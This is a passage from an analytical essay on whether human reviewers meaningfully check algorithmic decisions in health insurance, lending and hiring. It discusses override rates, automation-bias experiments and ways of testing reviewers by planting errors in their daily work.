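The figures from Texas suggest that review there had some effect. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals. If those figures are right, physicians reversed about 58% of the initial refusals. They may have been correcting poor decisions, or the doctors who made the requests may have supplied documents that were missing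 the first time. The figures cover a short period in one state.

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the six states received an estimated 15% fewer of the steroid injections than expected over the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, based on a comparison with the rest of the country. The researchers can't yet say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The same fall could have occurred whether clinicians correctly identified waste or approved every refusal without reading it.

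### What an override rate means

An override rate of 58% is high compared with the rate reported in Poland. From 2014, Polish employment offices used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Officials could change the profile but reportedly did so in only 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that officials lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended the scheme in 2019.

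The reported pressures make rubber-stamping likely, but the 0.58% does not establish it. If the system had been right 99.4% of the time, officials who checked everything carefully would have changed about as many profiles. The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on what reviewers do:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate

The false override rate here is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers change to wrong decisions. The table shows the formula's results for the lender's 300 recommended refusals a day.

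| Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1% |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 1% |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 5% |
| 15 | 1 | 14 | 5% |

Officers with an override rate of 1% could be catching every error or missing four in five. A rate of 5% is just as ambiguous, because officers could also reach it by overturning refusals more or less at random. A gatekeeper should therefore never demand a minimum override rate. Officers could meet it by approving a few loans each day without reading the files, and some of those borrowers would be unable to repay.

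The missing number is the system's error rate. To estimate it, the gatekeeper can have an experienced lender decide a random sample of applications again without seeing the score or the officer's decision. The override rate then sets an upper limit on the catch rate, since reviewers can't have corrected more errors than the number of recommendations they changed:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

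Officials caught at most 12% of the Polish system's errors if it was wrong in 5% of cases, and at most 3% if it was wrong in 20%.

An accurate system can also make its reviewers inattentive. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders worry staff will stop noticing mistakes when a model is right most of the time. A low override rate may then reflect both a good system and poor review, and the lender won't discover the poor review until the system gets worse.

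Time per case helps to show whether a low override rate reflects a good system or cursory review. If officers overturn 1% of refusals and typically spend eight minutes on a file, the system may simply be good, but fifteen seconds is too short for them to judge. The gatekeeper should also compare override rates on busy and quiet days. The system's refusals probably don't become more accurate when more applications arrive, so an override rate that halves whenever the caseload doubles suggests that officers are skipping files.

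Differences in officers' overturn rates are informative if the lender assigns files at random. Suppose each officer reviews 1,500 refusals a month, and three of them overturn about 60 each while the fourth overturns two. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The fourth may be skipping files or the other three may be too generous, so someone should recheck a sample from each. If files aren't assigned at random and the fourth officer handles only the simplest loans, the gap may mean nothing. Similar rates wouldn't prove that the reviews are good, since all four officers could be equally careless.

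Appeals provide evidence from outside the review team, but only about the refusals that patients contest. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, about 20 in every 10,000 patients appealed and about 18 of them won, but nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 would have won. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx refusals. To estimate the error rate among unappealed refusals, a gatekeeper would have to send a random sample of them through the same appeal process.

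Members of Congress have started asking for such figures on WISeR. Their June 2026 letter requested the numbers of approvals and refusals, how often people appealed, and how often they won their appeals (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). These figures would be much more useful if they came with the minutes each clinician spent per refusal.

### Whether reviewers are free to disagree

Reviewers with plenty of time may still lack the knowledge or power to change anything. In the dispute over its dismissed drivers, Uber told the Dutch courts that two members of its risk team had to agree before it deactivated an account. In April 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court found the human involvement largely symbolic, even though that rule sounds stricter than what most deployers promise. A second reviewer adds little if neither person can assess the evidence. The court reached a similar conclusion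 the same day about Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose systems scored drivers on how likely they were to commit fraud.

The law may require a deployer to give reviewers authority, but managers can take it away through targets. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for requests to approve expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for decisions on hospital discharge, according to a news report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group. Debby Day, a former medical director at the company, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the cases properly in that time, which is slightly less than the 4.8 minutes the fictional lender's officers have.

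The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If that is accurate, a case manager who thought a patient needed another week was allowed to disagree with the algorithm but would miss the target by doing so.

Some targets are necessary because patients suffer when reviewers take too long. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which WISeR approvals alone were taking four to eight weeks. A deployer can reasonably set a time limit if it employs enough people to meet it and also judges them on accuracy. The gatekeeper should ask for the targets and the bonus criteria in writing, because a lender that pays its officers per closed file gives them a reason to rush.

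Paperwork can have the same effect. Suppose an officer can accept a recommended refusal with one click but has to write a ten-minute explanation to overturn it. At 4.8 minutes per file, each disagreement takes the time she would have spent on two other applicants. Regulators can encourage this by accident. The ICO suggests logging overrides and the reasons for them, and a lender that did only this would be asking its officers to justify disagreement but not agreement. On the same page, the ICO also recommends recording what reviewers considered in making their final decision, which would apply to both.

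A one-minute note on every file would remove the imbalance, but 300 notes would take up a fifth of the four officers' day. The lender could instead require a reason for every override and for a random tenth of the agreements, chosen after the officer has decided. Officers would then know that they might have to explain any refusal. The notes would take them about 30 minutes a day in total.

Fear of blame may be harder to remove. If an officer approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, she can be blamed for the mistake. If she follows the score and wrongly refuses someone, the applicant will probably never find out that the refusal was wrong, and she can blame the software if he does. An officer who wants to keep her job will usually follow the score, even if nobody has told her to.

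When a wrong refusal does come to light, the reviewer may take the blame anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Early accounts of both stressed the operators' errors, although confusing controls and automation had also contributed.

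The lender's officers are in that position if they sign 300 refusals a day but have no say over how many files they receive, how accurate the score is or whether the lender hires a fifth officer. Disciplining one of them after a scandal would fix none of these problems. A gatekeeper can interview officers without their managers present and ask what happened the last time one of them overturned a refusal. It should also require the manager who sets the caseload to sign the lender's statement, because that manager can hire more officers or send them fewer files.

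## Judging whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations

Even if the fictional lender hires enough credit officers, stops rewarding speed and lets them overturn refusals without fear, an officer may accept a wrong refusal while the payslip that contradicts it is open on her screen. Researchers study how often this happens by deliberately giving people wrong recommendations.

If people do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, the wrong advice may have misled them, or they may have lacked the help that right advice gives. Only a comparison with people who got no advice can separate these effects. A gatekeeper doesn't need that comparison to learn how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but it is essential for finding out whether a hospital makes worse decisions than it did before it bought the software.

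### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with errors the researchers had inserted for three of the six patients.

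Doctors with the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with the flawed advice. This gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound ones, the doctors with flawed advice were right about 62% of the time when the recommendation was wrong, almost 29 points below the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

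The trial can't show that the training failed, because it included no untrained doctors. It also included no doctors without access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from help that the second group didn't get.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included the missing comparison in an earlier experiment with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed hospital patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by about 11 points when they saw predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that suspected pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar result among 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

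Experience helps, though less than a hospital might hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
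|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that measured only overall accuracy might see little reason to pay for senior staff. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated study of breast imaging, also found that more advanced training protected against the bias, but it had only 20 participants, who read written descriptions instead of images.

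The fictional hospital can't simply adopt any of these figures as its own catch rate. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues made half of the suggestions wrong for the doctors who received flawed advice. Radiologists who see one error in a hundred scans have less reason to stay alert, so they may catch a smaller share of errors. But they may also be more careful with a real patient than volunteers are with a fictional one.

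A more recent experiment shows which errors reviewers miss. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer to each, with its cited sources, and could change their own. The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer.

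In 48 instances, a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 instances where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support for the AI. Still, the result fits what one would expect at the lender. An officer will probably question a refusal given without a reason more readily than one with a plausible reason and a page reference, even if the page doesn't support that reason.

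### Recruiters and lenders who received biased recommendations

Unlike a misdiagnosis, discrimination by a hiring tool may not involve a recognisable mistake about any individual. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers correct this kind of error. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. The researchers matched four of the candidates for quality. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants.

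Participants first chose without AI, and favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs about half the time. They then saw recommendations from simulated AI systems with different degrees of bias. When the system recommended only White candidates for these jobs, participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-White candidates, participants favoured non-White candidates about 91% of the time. When the bias was moderate and copied from real language models, the system recommended White candidates in about 74% of cases and participants favoured them in 75%. Even participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant often shifted towards them.

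Most participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no clear difference. More importantly, the four serious candidates were equally good, so participants could sensibly let a recommendation decide between them, and nobody could have recognised the bias from one shortlist. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people follow a recommendation to hire a worse candidate over a better one.

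The result is still discouraging for a gatekeeper. The fictional employer's managers could study every CV and still pass on the software's bias, because the bias appears only when someone counts the results for hundreds of applicants. In an article for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fail to deal with this influence. They don't want to remove people from hiring, and the employer shouldn't do so either, but it shouldn't cite its managers as protection against discrimination. The gatekeeper should instead ask for selection rates by group, as New York City's bias audits do.

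An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, seems at first to contradict this. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do timed sums and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who saw 12 pairs of the earlier participants and chose whom to "hire" or "lend" to. The professionals knew each candidate's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they picked did well.

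A third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with advice which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when the AI rated one candidate two grades above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The AI may have been less useful than it looked, since the researchers had no separate group of people to test its predictions on.

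Professionals who chose alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. Professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design group, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

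So a deployer can have frequent overrides and still get biased results. In interviews after the experiment, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. An employer that wants managers to correct for bias therefore has to tell them to do it.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain why one group followed the AI and the other didn't. In the European experiment, the professionals had money at stake, knew how each system worked and had to state their preferences about candidates before seeing any advice. The American participants had none of these reasons to resist, and their candidates were equally good. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered most.

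### People who corrected the machine

People sometimes catch a system's errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. A tool gave each case a risk score, but for a time a technical fault made it miscalculate some of the inputs. The researchers later compared the scores the staff had seen with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

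The staff had information that the fault had not affected, because they could look up a family's history in the county's records and had heard the caller's account themselves. They were also free to disagree with the score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that staff used their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation even when the score was low.

This study is better evidence about daily work than a laboratory experiment, because the staff were dealing with real children and didn't know that anyone would study these decisions. But it covers only errors in which the tool used wrong facts and staff could find the right ones in a few clicks. If the tool had used the right facts but given them the wrong weight, the records would have helped much less. The correct score is also only an estimate of risk, so the study can't show that every departure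 from a wrong score was a good decision.

The Swedish MASAI trial gives a more favourable picture of people and AI working together. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report on about 106,000 women screened for breast cancer. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. For the other half, an AI system first estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

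That is a large gain, but it doesn't measure how often the radiologists noticed the system's mistakes. They could have accepted many wrong markings and still found more cancers overall because the right markings helped so much. A hospital that cites such a trial has good evidence for using the software but much weaker evidence that its radiologists correct its mistakes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another field trial in which doctors did not seem to copy an AI. A computer classifier could hardly distinguish doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot before their appointment from notes on other patients. This is evidence against doctors pasting whatever the chatbot writes into the record. But the notes would also have looked alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the result is little evidence of whether they would notice its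 mistakes.

Independent information seems to be the most important difference between these cases and the discouraging experiments. A reviewer can catch an error if she has information that the system lacks, or can check what it relied on. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is harder to check. The fictional lender's officers are fairly well placed to catch errors because they have the applicants' payslips and bank statements and could phone an employer. A hiring manager who sees only a dashboard of coloured scores has nothing to compare them with.

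Forming a view before seeing the software's recommendation should also help. An officer who has already written down that an applicant can afford the loan will notice if the software disagrees. If she sees the refusal first, she may read the file for reasons to justify it. The evidence for this is weaker than the argument, as the comparison of remedies below explains.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

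The better a system is, the more harm a reviewer can do by wrongly overriding it. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that its diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

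The system and the doctors worked through each case by asking questions and ordering tests, which is much closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam. But it was still a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is now studying the system with real patients at a hospital in Boston. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this difficult. A specialist would presumably have scored above 36%, but the figures don't show whether that score would have exceeded the system's 83%.

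Suppose one of these generalists reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses and replaced each one with her own whenever they differed. If her mistakes were unrelated to the system's, she would correct a wrong diagnosis in about 6% of the hard cases (0.36 × 0.17) and replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one in about 53% (0.64 × 0.83), introducing almost nine errors for every one she corrected.

Real reviewers don't insist on their own answer every time, and the dermatology experiment shows how they do. The AI system in it was right more often than the doctors were on their own. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report for all 736 answers work out as follows:

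| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

With the AI's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 got worse. But the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. When reviewing its answers, the doctors corrected 34% of the wrong ones, which removed 31 errors, but changed about 10% of the correct ones to wrong answers, which added 67.

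Other trials suggest the same. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions for medical teams, summarises several of doctors working with language models. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but not necessarily higher than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar result for diagnosis. So even if a hospital truthfully says that its doctors do better with the software, it may be wrong to assume that adding doctors improves on the software alone.

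Overrides that add more errors than they remove can still be worthwhile if the errors they remove are much worse. In the dermatology experiment, each caught error would have had to matter more than twice as much as each false override (67 ÷ 31 ≈ 2.2). Some decisions easily meet that condition. If a radiologist at the fictional hospital suspects a bleed that the software has not flagged, a false override means an unnecessary second scan, while a caught error may save a life. If she dismisses a bleed that the software did flag, a false override may do far more harm than a caught error prevents.

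Because of this asymmetry, the hospital could let any radiologist add a finding immediately but require a second opinion before anyone removes one. The lender's case is less clear, because a wrongly approved loan can also ruin a borrower. Requiring a second opinion limits the reviewer's authority, which the previous section gave good reasons to protect. The requirement should therefore apply only where an outside test has shown that overrides in that direction usually make decisions worse. The deployer's own claim that its software is excellent shouldn't be enough.

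### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

One reply is that human review serves purposes besides accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that people are easily influenced, but still consider them essential for their flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. These are real advantages, but a gatekeeper should ask what each requires in practice.

Accountability requires a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. The lender can name such a person without claiming that she improves the decisions. A credit officer who can't detect the system's errors would only be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for them, so it might be more honest to name the manager who chose the software and set its cut-off.

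Some unusual cases are a better reason for human review. A self-employed applicant who spent two years caring for a parent may look like a worse risk in the lender's data than she is. Researchers at HIIG, a German internet research institute, argue from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But Microsoft's hardest cases were also unusual, and its system did better on them than the generalists did, so rarity alone doesn't give a human reviewer the advantage. The reviewer has an advantage if they can find out something the software never received, such as why the applicant's income stopped, or if the case is unlike anything the software has been tested on.

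Contestability is probably the strongest of these reasons. An applicant who challenges a refusal often brings new facts, such as a corrected payslip, and somebody must have the power to act on them, even if the software is much better than the officer at judging a complete file. The officer might enter the corrected payslip and run the score again, which uses her knowledge without requiring her to judge better than the model. But a law such as Colorado's might not accept the new score as the review, because the reviewer there must not default to the system's output.

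The deployer should therefore say what its reviewers are for. If the hospital says they catch errors, it needs a catch rate and a count of false overrides. If the lender says they hear objections, it needs records of what applicants submitted and what the officers changed as a result. A deployer with neither kind of evidence shouldn't be allowed to justify its reviewers by citing "accountability" alone.

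### How well the remedies work

Deployers often promise to reduce automation bias with training or explanations. Researchers have tested several remedies, but on different tasks, so the effects below are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of AI training | Flawed advice still lowered doctors' reasoning scores by 14 points, after adjustment (Qazi and colleagues) | No untrained group |
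| A test of unconscious bias before screening CVs | Choices shifted by about 13% against stereotypes (Wilson and colleagues) | Differences between individual groups not statistically significant |
| Explanations of a biased model | Accuracy 2 points higher than without them, which could be chance (Jabbour and colleagues) | One type of visual explanation |
| Warning of likely errors, with a traffic light | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher (*Mitigating Automation Bias*) | Two measures tested together |
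| Doctor's answer before the AI's | Accuracy up 12 points from the doctor's own first answer (Chanda and colleagues) | No group that saw the AI first |

Training is the easiest remedy to promise because a certificate proves that it happened. In the Pakistani trial, a serious problem remained after 20 hours of training, though an untrained group might have done even worse. A general course also can't teach an officer where the system she uses goes wrong. The lender's test at least covers errors she will meet, since it is based on known weaknesses such as irregular income. In hiring, participants made less stereotyped choices when they took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs. Their scores did not predict their decisions, so perhaps the reminder mattered more than anything the test revealed.

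Explanations of AI predictions have not helped clinicians much so far. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of an X-ray had led the biased model to its prediction. These parts were sometimes irrelevant, which a careful reader could have noticed, but accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which explanations made doctors agree more often with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

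An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, as the cited sources did in the dermatology experiment. The lender should still show the reasons for a score, because an officer can't check whether the software misread a payslip unless she knows that it used the payslip. Explanations are more likely to help when they point the reviewer to a fact she can verify than when they give her an argument to accept. The gatekeeper could ask to see ten explanations for refusals that later turned out to be wrong, and judge whether an officer could have noticed the errors from them.

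*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in June 2026, reports the best measured result against deliberately wrong advice. In a design similar to the Pakistani trial's, 72 trained doctors assessed six fictional patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a colour and number rating each recommendation's likely reliability. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different developers. Doctors shown this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

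This remedy takes only three more queries per case and hardly any of the doctor's time. But the errors in the trial may have been easy to catch, because the researchers inserted errors that ChatGPT did not make by itself, and other good models could probably recognise many of them. Natural errors are harder to catch because models with similar training may share them, and then a wrong recommendation gets a green light. The trial's average also doesn't show whether doctors checked green recommendations less carefully. If the lender adopts such a signal, its tests should include wrong refusals that the signal rated as safe.

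Delaying the AI's output until the reviewer has formed a view is sensible but has less direct support. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before they could use a chatbot, and their accuracy rose afterwards. Both this exercise and the dermatology experiment show that people can benefit from AI after committing to an answer, but neither had a comparison group that saw the AI first. The trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders. Doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, so that trial gives no reason to expect a large gain from the delay.

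Whatever its effect on accuracy, delaying the output also produces a record of the reviewer's judgment before seeing it, a kind of evidence that one of Colorado's August drafts listed. The lender could use these records to count how often an officer changed a correct judgment to match a wrong score, as Chanda and colleagues did with dermatologists.

The lender would have to reorganise its work to get this record. Its officers review only recommended refusals, so they know the software's recommendation as soon as a file arrives, even if the lender hides the score. To conceal it, the lender would have to mix in applications that the software recommends approving. Adding 100 of these to the 300 refusals each day would increase the officers' work by a third. The lender could instead do this on one day a month, or for a random tenth of the files, and learn nearly as much about its officers with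 a fraction of the extra work.

Adding a second officer is the most expensive remedy, and its value depends on whether she sees the score and the first officer's decision. Suppose each officer would miss 60% of the wrong refusals. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 36%. If the second officer sees the score and the first decision and defers to them, the lender still misses 60%. In practice the result will fall somewhere in between, because two officers tend to find the same files difficult.

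The Swedish screening trial suggests a way to limit the cost. It kept two readers for the mammograms with the highest estimated risk and used one for most of the rest. The lender could send a second officer only the refusals where another model's output conflicts with the score, plus a random sample of the other refusals to find errors both models make. The second officer should receive the payslips and bank statements without the score, the other model's output or her colleague's note.

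## Testing the review and setting the terms of permission

A gatekeeper can't learn from published experiments how many wrong refusals the fictional lender's four officers catch. Someone has to test those officers on that system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such a test with a checklist, where an auditor might tick off that reviewers know about automation bias and have a stop button. They consider checklists efficient but warn that a deployer can pass one without effective oversight. A test measures effectiveness directly, but it costs more and needs people who know how to run experiments.

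### Agreeing on what counts as wrong

The tester can start with the lender's closed files. Three experienced loan officers from outside the company decide each one under the lender's written policy, without seeing the score or the original decision. If the software recommended a refusal and all three would lend, the file is a known wrong refusal. If the three disagree, the tester leaves the file out.

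They have to do this before the officers see any test files. Langer and colleagues point out that a deployer could, in hindsight, justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible one. Similarly, a lender whose officers missed 40 errors could argue that 30 of them were judgment calls.

Leaving out the disputed files makes the test easier than the job, so the tester should report how many were left out. If the outside lenders disagreed on a third of the files, a catch rate of 80% applies only to the clearer two thirds.

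### Why people miss rare errors

The quickest test would be to give the officers 100 files one morning, half of them wrong refusals. This would probably overstate the share of errors they catch in their usual work, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured this effect among radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

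The six knew they were in an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But they seem to have had little reason to try harder for an experiment than for women they believed to be real patients.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to say they have found one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large drop in that willingness, but no reliable change in people's ability to distinguish targets from other items. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that larger effects were more likely to be published and that the true effect is smaller. A credit officer might similarly notice an odd payslip but dismiss it because the last fifty that looked odd turned out to be fine.

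Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) emphasise attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter shifts should help, though they would do less for an officer who sees the discrepancy and dismisses it.

These experiments mostly involved searching pictures for letters, weapons or tumours, whereas a credit officer compares documents, so the effect at the lender could be larger or smaller. The effect is also hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was adding short periods of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

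### Planting errors in the daily work

A realistic test therefore has to take place during ordinary work. The tester copies a closed file, changes the name, address and account numbers, and adds it to the officers' queue with the wrong recommendation attached. The lender's software sends the officer's decision to the tester and blocks any letter to the applicant or report to a credit agency.

Evans and colleagues took similar precautions. They invented names and identity numbers for the planted cases, kept those cases out of the official results, and revealed that a case was planted only when a radiologist tried to report it as abnormal. An ethics board approved the study, and all the radiologists agreed to take part. None reported recognising a planted case.

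Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is more cautious. It would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause a real error. In its example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin for a doctor to notice and correct. The agency is right that nobody should alter a recommendation about a real patient or borrower. But an invented loan application puts no real applicant at risk, and officers in a separate test environment would know they were being tested. Such an environment suits training before launch, but its results would probably overstate the officers' catch rate in daily work.

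A fake emergency scan at the fictional hospital could delay a radiologist from reading a real one. Evans and colleagues used screening images that radiologists read in batches, hours or days after the appointment. The hospital could likewise plant errors among its routine scans. It could test the review of urgent scans in a simulation, though this would probably overstate how often radiologists catch errors.

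At the lender, planting two errors a day would give the tester 100 in 50 working days. Wrong recommendations would rise from 15 in 300 daily to 17 in 302, which the officers are unlikely to notice. If the software were wrong only 0.5% of the time, two a day would more than double the error rate, so the tester would have to plant fewer each day.

### Keeping officers from recognising the test

Airports have long used planted errors to test baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

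Screeners can sometimes tell that a planted image is fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners rated about 34% as unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted images, but someone who learns to recognise unrealistic images can score well without getting better at finding bombs.

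Planted loan files can have similar giveaways, such as an application number out of sequence or a payslip from three years ago. After the test, the tester could show the officers a mixture of real and planted files and ask them which are planted. If the officers do much better than chance, the catch rate is unreliable.

Managers may also warn officers about a test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through American checkpoints. Local staff of TSA, the airport security agency, normally ran these tests. When TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, screeners did worse. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the results with local managers. At the lender, an outside tester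 should choose the files and dates and keep them secret from both managers and officers.

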